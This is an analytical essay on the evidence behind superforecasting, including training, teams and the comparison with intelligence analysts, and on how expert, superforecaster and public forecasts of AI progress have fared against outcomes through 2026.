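For people working alone, 45 minutes of training in probability cut the score by 6% to 10% in every period of both years. Kokotajlo reports that the benefit appeared in all four years of the tournament. People in teams seem to have gained less from the training, at least in the second year.

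Teams helped more, especially as a question neared its end. Among untrained people, working in a team cut the second-year score by 17% in a question's first week and by 38% in its last, probably because members shared news. So it isn't surprising that summaries disagree about the size of the gain. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* gives 10%, and a passage that Kokotajlo quotes gives 23%.

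The evidence for the effects of training and teamwork is strong because forecasters were randomly assigned to training and to teams, and few dropped out. The second year was only partly a new experiment, since many returning forecasters stayed in their old groups. Some people in that year's "no training" groups had taken the scenario lesson the year before, which would make training look less useful than it was.

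### The top sixty

After the first year, the project took the five best forecasters from each of the 12 groups, called them superforecasters, and put them into five elite teams of 12. It repeated the selection every year.

The project chose the 2% cut-off for superforecasters. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that this is not a discovery that 2% of people are superforecasters. Nobody has shown a gap between the sixtieth forecaster and the sixty-first. Because the project took five people from each group, the sixth-best person in a strong group could miss out while a weaker forecaster who led another group got in.

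Mellers and her co-authors treated the second year as a test of luck against skill. If the 60 had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. They found "no evidence of Year 2 regression to the mean". In the table above, the superforecasters' scores are a third to a half lower than those of trained people in ordinary teams, and their first-week forecasts were about as accurate as the last-week forecasts of untrained people working alone. The second-year questions were new, so luck in the first year cannot explain this. (The ordinary groups had each lost their five best members, which widened the gap slightly.)

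The comparison can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of their surroundings. In nine of the 12 groups, people had no team in the first year, so 45 of the 60 superforecasters went from having no teammates to having eleven very good ones. The random assignment showed that even an ordinary team helps a great deal. A drop in performance from fading luck and a gain from teammates could therefore have cancelled out. To separate the two effects, the project would have had to leave a randomly chosen half of the 60 in their original conditions.

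Other figures suggest that some regression did occur. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 implies that only about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again, and a 70% rate would require a correlation of about 0.95. The elite teams may have kept their members at the top, or superforecasters may have made so many forecasts that luck affected their scores less.

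The project's later paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that the group stayed accurate for a second consecutive year and concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created. The second year is better evidence of skill than the first, because members who stayed on had already had elite teammates the year before. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which uses two seasons of tournament data, also found that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. So choosing people by their records works, but the project's data don't show how well a superforecaster would do without the team.

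### "About 30 percent better"

The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts reached the public through David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. Ignatius criticised the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone and internet data, and used the Good Judgment Project to argue that more secret data doesn't produce better judgment. He wrote that the project's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average government analyst with access to intercepted messages. He attributed the finding to an unnamed participant in the project, and didn't say how many questions it covered or how the analysts had made their forecasts.

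The claim changed as people repeated it. In April 2014, National Public Radio said that, "according to one report", the project's predictions were often better than those of analysts with classified information. Campbell (2015), in *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes that story as the reason she heard of the project. A 2017 article by Mellers, Tetlock and others stated that superforecasters had outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions. Tetlock made a more careful claim in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, saying that the project had beaten "a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by 25 or 30 percent.

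These claims make different comparisons. Ignatius compared the best volunteers with the average analyst, the radio story compared the project's predictions with those of analysts, and Tetlock compared the project with a market.

### What the 2015 study compared

The 2017 article cited a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager responsible for the tournament, and three colleagues, a 2015 draft of which has circulated. Using data from the tournament's third year, they compared the project's methods with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts with security clearances traded using play money. The comparison covered 139 questions that the project's volunteers had answered and that had also run on the market. The market scored 0.23, and the best of the project's methods scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores.

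That method was a formula called "All Surveys Logit", which combined the latest forecasts from a selection of the volunteers who had entered probabilities, giving more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and high scores on psychological tests. It then extremized the combined forecast, pushing it closer to 0 or 1. The 0.15 is therefore the formula's score, not that of any individual forecaster or team of superforecasters. The 0.23 is the score of a market price, which many analysts may have disagreed with.

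A formula can improve a crowd's score by itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a crowd's average forecast is 60% for each of a set of events, and 85% of them happen. The crowd's Brier score is 0.19. If a statistician learns from past questions that such a crowd's forecasts are too close to 50%, and changes every 60% to 85%, the score falls to 0.13. That is an improvement of about a third, although no forecaster has learned anything new about the events.

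The consultancy Arb reviewed every comparison between forecasters and experts it could find, including Goldstein's study. Its review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), reports two further results from the study that are seldom mentioned. The project also ran a prediction market for its volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

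A writer could therefore have truthfully reported from the same study that the volunteers beat the analysts by a third, tied with them, or lost to them. The comparison that ended in a tie is the best guide to whether the volunteers knew more, because both groups used the same kind of system. In that comparison, secret information gave the analysts no visible advantage. This is surprising and supports part of Ignatius's argument, but it doesn't show that the volunteers were better forecasters.

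The formula probably beat the project's own market because of its method, since both drew on similar volunteers. Arb suspects that the same formula would also have improved the analysts' forecasts considerably and closed some of the gap. This is plausible, but nobody has published a test. Markets also differ in accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which a market with an automated dealer that always quotes a price was more accurate than one where traders had to find each other.

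The scoring may have favored the formula, because Goldstein's team picked it as the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results. Picking a winner this way usually overstates how good it is, but that matters little here because several of the other methods were within 2% of it.

IARPA averaged each question's score over the days it was open, and Arb notes that this rewards exaggeration when an event can end a question early. Suppose a question runs for 100 days, and there is a 50% chance that the event happens on day 50 and closes it. The first day's forecast counts for one-fiftieth of the score if the event happens, but only one-hundredth if it doesn't. The forecast with the best expected score that day is therefore 67%, even though the true probability is 50%. The volunteers who typed in probabilities had this incentive to exaggerate, but the traders in both markets did not. It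 is unknown how much the exaggeration helped the formula.

### The review and the reply

Arb's review at first contained a mistake much like the one it was meant to correct. The reviewers originally wrote that Goldstein had shown *superforecasters* outperforming the intelligence community by using a better formula. A commenter, Tim Oliver, objected that the formula had drawn on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. One reviewer defended the wording, partly because Mellers and Tetlock had used it in their own article. The reviewers then asked Good Judgment, which confirmed that the study had no pool of only superforecasters, and they corrected the text.

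Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, a director and a senior vice president of Good Judgment, published the company's reply a few weeks after the review. They concede that the company has no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst, and that "imprecise language" on its website added to the confusion. These admissions are easy to believe because they go against the company's interest.

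They also show that Ignatius can't have relied on the finished study, because fewer than 20% of its 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. They suggest that he might have seen results from the second year, but they don't know. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on government forecasting, says that somebody leaked early results to Ignatius. The most famous number about superforecasters therefore comes from either a small part of a study or unpublished figures. The full study later gave a similar percentage, which is some support for the leaked number but not for the description of who had beaten whom.

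The reply then argues indirectly for superforecasters. In the fourth year the project ran a market just for them, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the formula's on the same questions. The formula had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier, so a superforecaster market would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because the two comparisons used different questions, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large when there are few questions. The fourth-year result does suggest that the people matter as well as the formula, because a market of ordinary volunteers had not matched the formula.

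Even if the inference is right, it compares selected people with unselected ones. The project picked its best forecasters out of thousands based on their records, but nobody selected the analysts this way. It would be fairer to compare the superforecasters with the top 2% of traders in the analysts' market, working together in teams.

The analysts in the market may not have been experts on the questions either. Participants chose their own questions, and Ruhl points out that analysts specialise, and that someone who follows politics in the Horn of Africa might have bet on the rouble. The records that might show whether analysts bet within their specialties are classified.

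Arb found little evidence on the wider question of whether good forecasters beat experts. In the best published study, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, then unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. Arb is still 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. The review took about two working weeks and covers few studies, so it shows that the claim about experts lacks support but doesn't rule it out.

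### The market against written reports

Intelligence analysts normally make forecasts in written reports, using phrases such as "we cannot rule out". Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that many scholars and officials think critics of the agencies generalise from a handful of famous failures. Nobody can check whether the critics are unfair, because the agencies don't systematically score their estimates.

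Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to fill this gap in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They turned statements in 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014 into 99 questions and posted them on the internal market. Five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports then read them and estimated the probability the reports implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 0.302 and the reports' implied probabilities by 0.416.

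The market had newer information, since it got the questions 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. If this explained its lead, the lead should have been bigger for older reports, but Stastny and Lehner found that it was 0.170 for the shortest delays and 0.017 for the longest. Asking the readers to allow for recent events reduced the reports' error only to 0.394.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data. The five readers had also given their own opinion on each question, before and after reading the report. These are the Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale:

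| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Internal prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

Five analysts, each working alone, did as well as a market with several hundred regular traders, and perhaps better once they had read the reports, so it is hard to attribute the market's lead to the wisdom of the crowd. Mandel also argues that the readers failed to keep their own views out of their interpretations. Readers who were better forecasters themselves attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. That correlation rests on only five people, and they answered different sets of questions, so a reader who got harder questions would have scored worse on both measures. It still casts doubt on whether the 0.252 figure measures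 the reports at all.

On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, readings of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. If one experienced colleague reads a report as 20% and another reads it as 70%, nobody can score its forecast. This seems to be the study's most useful result, and it doesn't depend on which group forecast more accurately.

Neither side compared the forecasts with the simplest baseline, which is to give every event the same probability. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who had answered 20% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, better than both the market and the reports. Any constant answer from 0% up to about 38% would also have beaten the market. These comparisons are approximate because Mandel's scores count a question once for each reader. Nobody could have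 known the 18% figure beforehand, but it is fairly safe to guess that most events on a list of alarming possibilities won't happen.

This is partly unfair to the analysts. When they warn that one militia might confront another, they are trying to prepare officials for the possibility, but the researchers turned such warnings into yes-or-no questions. Analysts have done well in other settings. Stastny and Lehner cite studies of Canadian intelligence forecasts, whose probabilities were much closer to the observed frequencies than those of the market or the reports in this comparison.

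Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) write that the internal market and the tournament's formula were often more accurate than traditional analysis, though Mandel's results make the claim about the market less certain. The agencies hardly used either one. Samotin and her co-authors found from interviews that roughly two finished intelligence reports a year cited the market or the formula, and the market has since closed.

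### The questions nobody asked

Tetlock had scored political forecasts before. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked professionals to give probabilities for events such as a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev or a peaceful end to apartheid. According to Mellers and colleagues, the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

The book's "dilettantes" were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own specialty, and its experts did far better than undergraduates. Many people nonetheless remember the book as proof that well-informed amateurs match experts, as one of Arb's reviewers did before checking.

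In 2007 the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's book understated how much experts know. He argued that experts would have done well on the questions Tetlock left out because their answers were obvious. Easy questions would improve an expert's average Brier score, just as easy contracts improve an exchange's, while someone who always said 50% would still score 0.25. Including them would therefore make experts look better against chance even though their knowledge hadn't changed.

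Caplan was right that "no better than chance" reflects the choice of questions as much as the experts' ability. But easy questions raise an expert's relative score only if the competitor gets them wrong. A simple rule that predicts little change also does well on them, so adding them would do little to put experts ahead of the statistical models that beat them. Easy questions are worth including when deciding whether to consult an expert or a random member of the public, because the public may not find them easy, but hard questions are more informative when choosing between an expert and a good model.

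The same objection applies to the IARPA tournament, where the organisers left out questions with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. This makes the superforecasters' record more impressive, since they could not build up a good score on near-certainties, but the tournament gives little evidence on unlikely events, for which the difference between 1% and 5% may matter a lot. A public tournament also needs outcomes that the public can see, so it could not include questions whose answers stay secret, which are probably the ones where secret information helps analysts most.

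### How far ahead

The questions in the tournament's first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418 days. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes the program's events as typically resolving within 12 months. The gains from training and teams, and the yearly selections of superforecasters, are therefore based on forecasts made weeks or months ahead.

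Within that range, the superforecasters' advantage was large. According to a passage Kokotajlo quotes, across all four years they were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. Kokotajlo warns that this wouldn't necessarily hold for other kinds of questions, because information about some subjects goes out of date much faster than information about others.

The superforecasters' advantage was proportionally smaller on forecasts made earlier. In the last week of a question, their score was 73% lower than that of untrained people working alone, compared with 46% lower in the first week. The gap might keep narrowing over longer periods, because good forecasters are quick to find and use news, and the relevant news hasn't happened yet. Kokotajlo summarizes the research as showing that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less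 so at five, ten or twenty. The tournament had no questions that far ahead, so it didn't test forecasts of what AI would be able to do decades later.

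## How forecasts about AI have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Philip Tetlock, asked superforecasters to forecast much further ahead than IARPA had. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and others about whether humanity would survive the century. The organisers wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the near future well shared any particular view of the far future.

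By September 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers all 38, including four AI results. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
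| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The experts gave each result 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were unrelated, multiplying those ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' judgment of AI. But all four happened largely because language models improved quickly, so the evidence is probably much closer to 3 to 1.

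Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about their own subjects.

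Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile among the participants. But individual participants did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

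The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule would have done very badly on the four AI results. So the tournament is a fair test of forecasting across several kinds of risk, but its overall scores are little help in deciding whose AI forecasts to trust.

The organisers also found that the most and least accurate short-run forecasters were about equally worried about existential risk by 2100, and none of the correlations between accuracy and worry differed significantly from zero. This isn't strong evidence that no link exists, because scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck. If only a tenth of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry would produce a correlation of only about 0.13 between scores and worry. With 169 people, chance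 alone produces a correlation at least that large about one time in ten. Nobody can yet use the tournament's scores to decide whether to trust the worried or the unworried participants.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

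Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had found the same error when he followed forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and that the actual results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". However, his findings overlap with the institute's, because his 2023 scoring included forecasts from its tournament.

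### A panel that keeps answering

Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on the first three rounds, which included 339 experts. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

The experts and superforecasters on this panel mostly agree. For example, the experts' median forecast for the worldwide capacity of the largest data centers in 2030 was 92 gigawatts and the superforecasters' was 86, up from 36 in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that when the two groups differ, the experts tend to expect more progress.

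One of the newest forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. When the survey's eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the round ended.

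Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the other groups. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and experts therefore shrank by about half. On METR's measure, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median forecast for when a model will manage eight-hour tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

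In another round, the three groups' median forecasts for when AI would beat superforecasters on a standard test ranged from 2028 to 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

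Some of the panel's forecasts are hard to score because of how the organisers worded the questions. One question described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, objected that respondents who expected even less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. The question also asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for a scenario they thought impossible. According to the comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it then revised its report.

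### What researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school essay or playing Angry Birds, and 352 replied. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers, taken together, had got the pace of progress "just right". The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded from several kinds of evidence that the language models of 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both verdicts can be true, because the 32 milestones covered robots and games as well as language, and underestimates of progress in one area could offset overestimates in another.

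The most recent survey with a forecast that can be scored dates from December 2024 and covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving an important open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. That is a huge miss, but it is one milestone from a long list, and people are quoting it because of how it turned out.

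The Metaculus community, which beat a simple base rate by less on AI questions than on others, has also overestimated AI progress. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check. Early in 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 52% to 78.5%. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Only 15 people had answered, so this is a weak test of Metaculus.

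### Forecasts for 2025, scored whole

More than 400 people forecast that same FrontierMath score in a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Their median was 40%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* goes through every question in the survey, including the embarrassing ones. These are the questions with numerical answers:

| Question | Level given to forecasters | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
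|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
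| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most respondents answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%. The median benchmark forecasts were still good, with misses in both directions. The largest error was on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting point was already several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even someone who started from the true figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple would have predicted only $19 billion, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold.

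The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for hacking would rise during the year, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, giving the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so forecasts on that question could not be scored. Forecasters had to predict how OpenAI would rate its models as well as what the models could do, and some had expected the company to avoid reporting high levels.

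The respondents were not a representative sample. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, half of them expected machines that could outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI above 10%. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, who did slightly but not significantly better. This suggests that any accuracy did not come simply from always guessing high in a year of fast progress.

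### Todd's 18 months

The broadest recent comparison is by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own as a member of the institute's panel. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

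| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks done with 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in the spring |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
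| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panelist's error was even larger. Todd attributes part of the error to misjudging exponential growth. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it rises from 10% to 20% as quickly as it rose from 2% to 4%, but people tend to expect the next step to be another two points. The rest came from doubt that a speed-up that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

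The choice of questions biases this comparison towards its conclusion in several ways. Todd published in October, and most of the forecasts were for the end of December. When a quantity can only rise, a forecast that is too low can fail before the deadline, but one that is too high can't. Suppose half of a panel guesses too low and the other half too high. By October, some of the low guesses have failed and none of the high ones have, so the panel seems to have erred in only one direction. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of all the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which Todd concedes may be too high.

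The timing can't explain the largest misses. The FrontierMath score was already almost three times Todd's forecast with three months left, and no December result could make a forecast of 23% accurate for a benchmark that had reached 53% a year earlier. The timing matters more for the forecasts of revenue and three-hour tasks, whose final errors won't be known until the year ends.

Todd's admissions of having been too cautious deserve a little less credit than they seem to, because they support Todd's long-held argument that AI is moving fast. The errors are public and easy to check, so this is a reason to question the choice of examples, not their accuracy.

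The comparison also covers mostly benchmarks, where there was already a steep trend that forecasters could underestimate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. It is therefore fair to say that almost everyone underestimated AI's test scores and sales, but not its effect on the economy as a whole.

### Counting only the loud ones

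The website AI Forecast Ledger, which grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, shows a quite different record. By September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 predictions. Five had settled, and only one of those, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code within months, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

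Two of those four predictions came from heads of AI companies that Todd considers only slightly too optimistic, and Musk runs one too. The scoring rule explains some of the difference. The Ledger asks whether an event happened by the deadline, and Todd asks how late it was. By Todd's reckoning, things that company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18. A leader who says "six months" about something that takes 14 has failed on one scale and is off by eight months on the other. Someone planning a budget for next year should care about the deadline, while someone deciding whether a government ought to prepare for a capability at all can live with the delay. (If the error is proportional, though, a forecast of five years could turn into 15.)

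The rest of the difference comes from which predictions people pick. Bold claims by famous people get attention because they are extreme, and extreme claims usually fail. An extreme example of this selection is The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which collects failed forecasts and ones that are still open. It includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. These are real mistakes by very capable people, but the list leaves out their successes.

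Many public statements about the future of AI can't be scored. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated remarks, includes Anthony Aguirre's that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. No observation in 2027 could show whether he was right. The journalist Kevin Roose's forecast in the same collection, that a company would probably claim to have built AGI in 2026 or 2027, is easy to check. The annual State of AI Report avoids some of these problems by publishing a fixed list of predictions and grading it a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine, including one that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable when an AI agent buys something. The same people make, choose and grade the predictions, but at least the total against which successes are counted is fixed in advance.

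### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

*What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT, has one of the best reputations of any forecast about AI. It described each of the next five years, predicting that chatbots would become popular with the public and that companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single model. It predicted some advances too late. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as expert humans in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was among the top tenth of players in an online league by late 2022.

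Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop where other people also wrote imagined futures. Hardly anyone quotes theirs now, but that would be expected whether Kokotajlo was the most skilled of them or the luckiest. The essay is still stronger evidence of skill than a correct yes/no forecast, because a detailed story about five years can go wrong in many places. Some people who worked at AI companies at the time found it less wild than outsiders did, so it may be best to compare the essay with what a well-informed insider expected in 2021. Few insiders wrote their expectations down.

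Kokotajlo and several co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then becomes far more capable than people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario's predictions for its first year. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. A change that the scenario expected in six months but that took nine would count as 67%. Overall, they estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, and Todd, citing a later update, gives 70% to 90%.

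The accuracy of the individual forecasts varied widely. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench Verified record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation passed $500 billion in October instead of June. But its annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. Anthropic's was around $65 billion by September 2026, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company at that point.

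The authors graded their own predictions, so their choice of summary figure matters. They headlined 65%, the average over categories, because they thought it the better measure, although averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% and the median prediction was at 84%. They also report two figures for METR's measure of task length. Progress was at 104% of the pace of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, because that curve contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the steeper, published curve, so 66% is the fairer grade for what the authors told the public.

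The American inventor Ray Kurzweil rated his own forecasts higher than outside judges did. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong then split the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated fewer than half true or weakly true. In a second exercise, volunteers rated more than half of the book's predictions for 2019 plainly false.

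Much of the gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translate between languages. Such software existed, but graders have to decide whether people "commonly" used it. A claim like this leaves room for a lenient grader, which a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench does not.

### The sceptics' record

The psychologist Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of claims about AI, has been right to doubt some of the boldest predictions. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) recalls that Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it and got no reply. In August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus offered another million. Somebody who moves the date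 each time a forecast fails will eventually be right if the predicted event ever happens, much as Steven Levitt's mother was right about some stock market crashes.

Marcus has also been badly wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made what Todd counts as one of the few correct forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus called it "pure fantasy", and 14 months later OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. At the end of 2024 Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage set out ten challenges, some that ordinary people could meet and some that only exceptional people could. The challenges concern the end of 2027, so they will be a better test than either quotation.

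A sceptic who says "not yet" to every claim about AI will be more accurate than the enthusiasts on the largest claims with the shortest deadlines, but less accurate on narrow tests where scores are already rising. Marcus and the superforecasters of 2022 both underestimated progress in mathematics, where a proof or an answer is easy to check. The people who predicted that the economy would carry on roughly as before were right.

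### Skill or pace

Forecasters who predicted fast AI progress now have good records, but their successes are weaker evidence of skill if they all depended on the general pace of progress. Suppose a skilled forecaster has an 80% chance of correctly predicting whether progress over the next few years will be fast or slow, while a guesser has a 50% chance. Progress turns out to be fast, and someone who predicted this gets ten benchmark questions right. If the questions were ten independent tests with these same chances, the correct answers would multiply the odds that the person is skilled by about 110. If the general pace decided all ten, they would multiply the odds by only 1.6.

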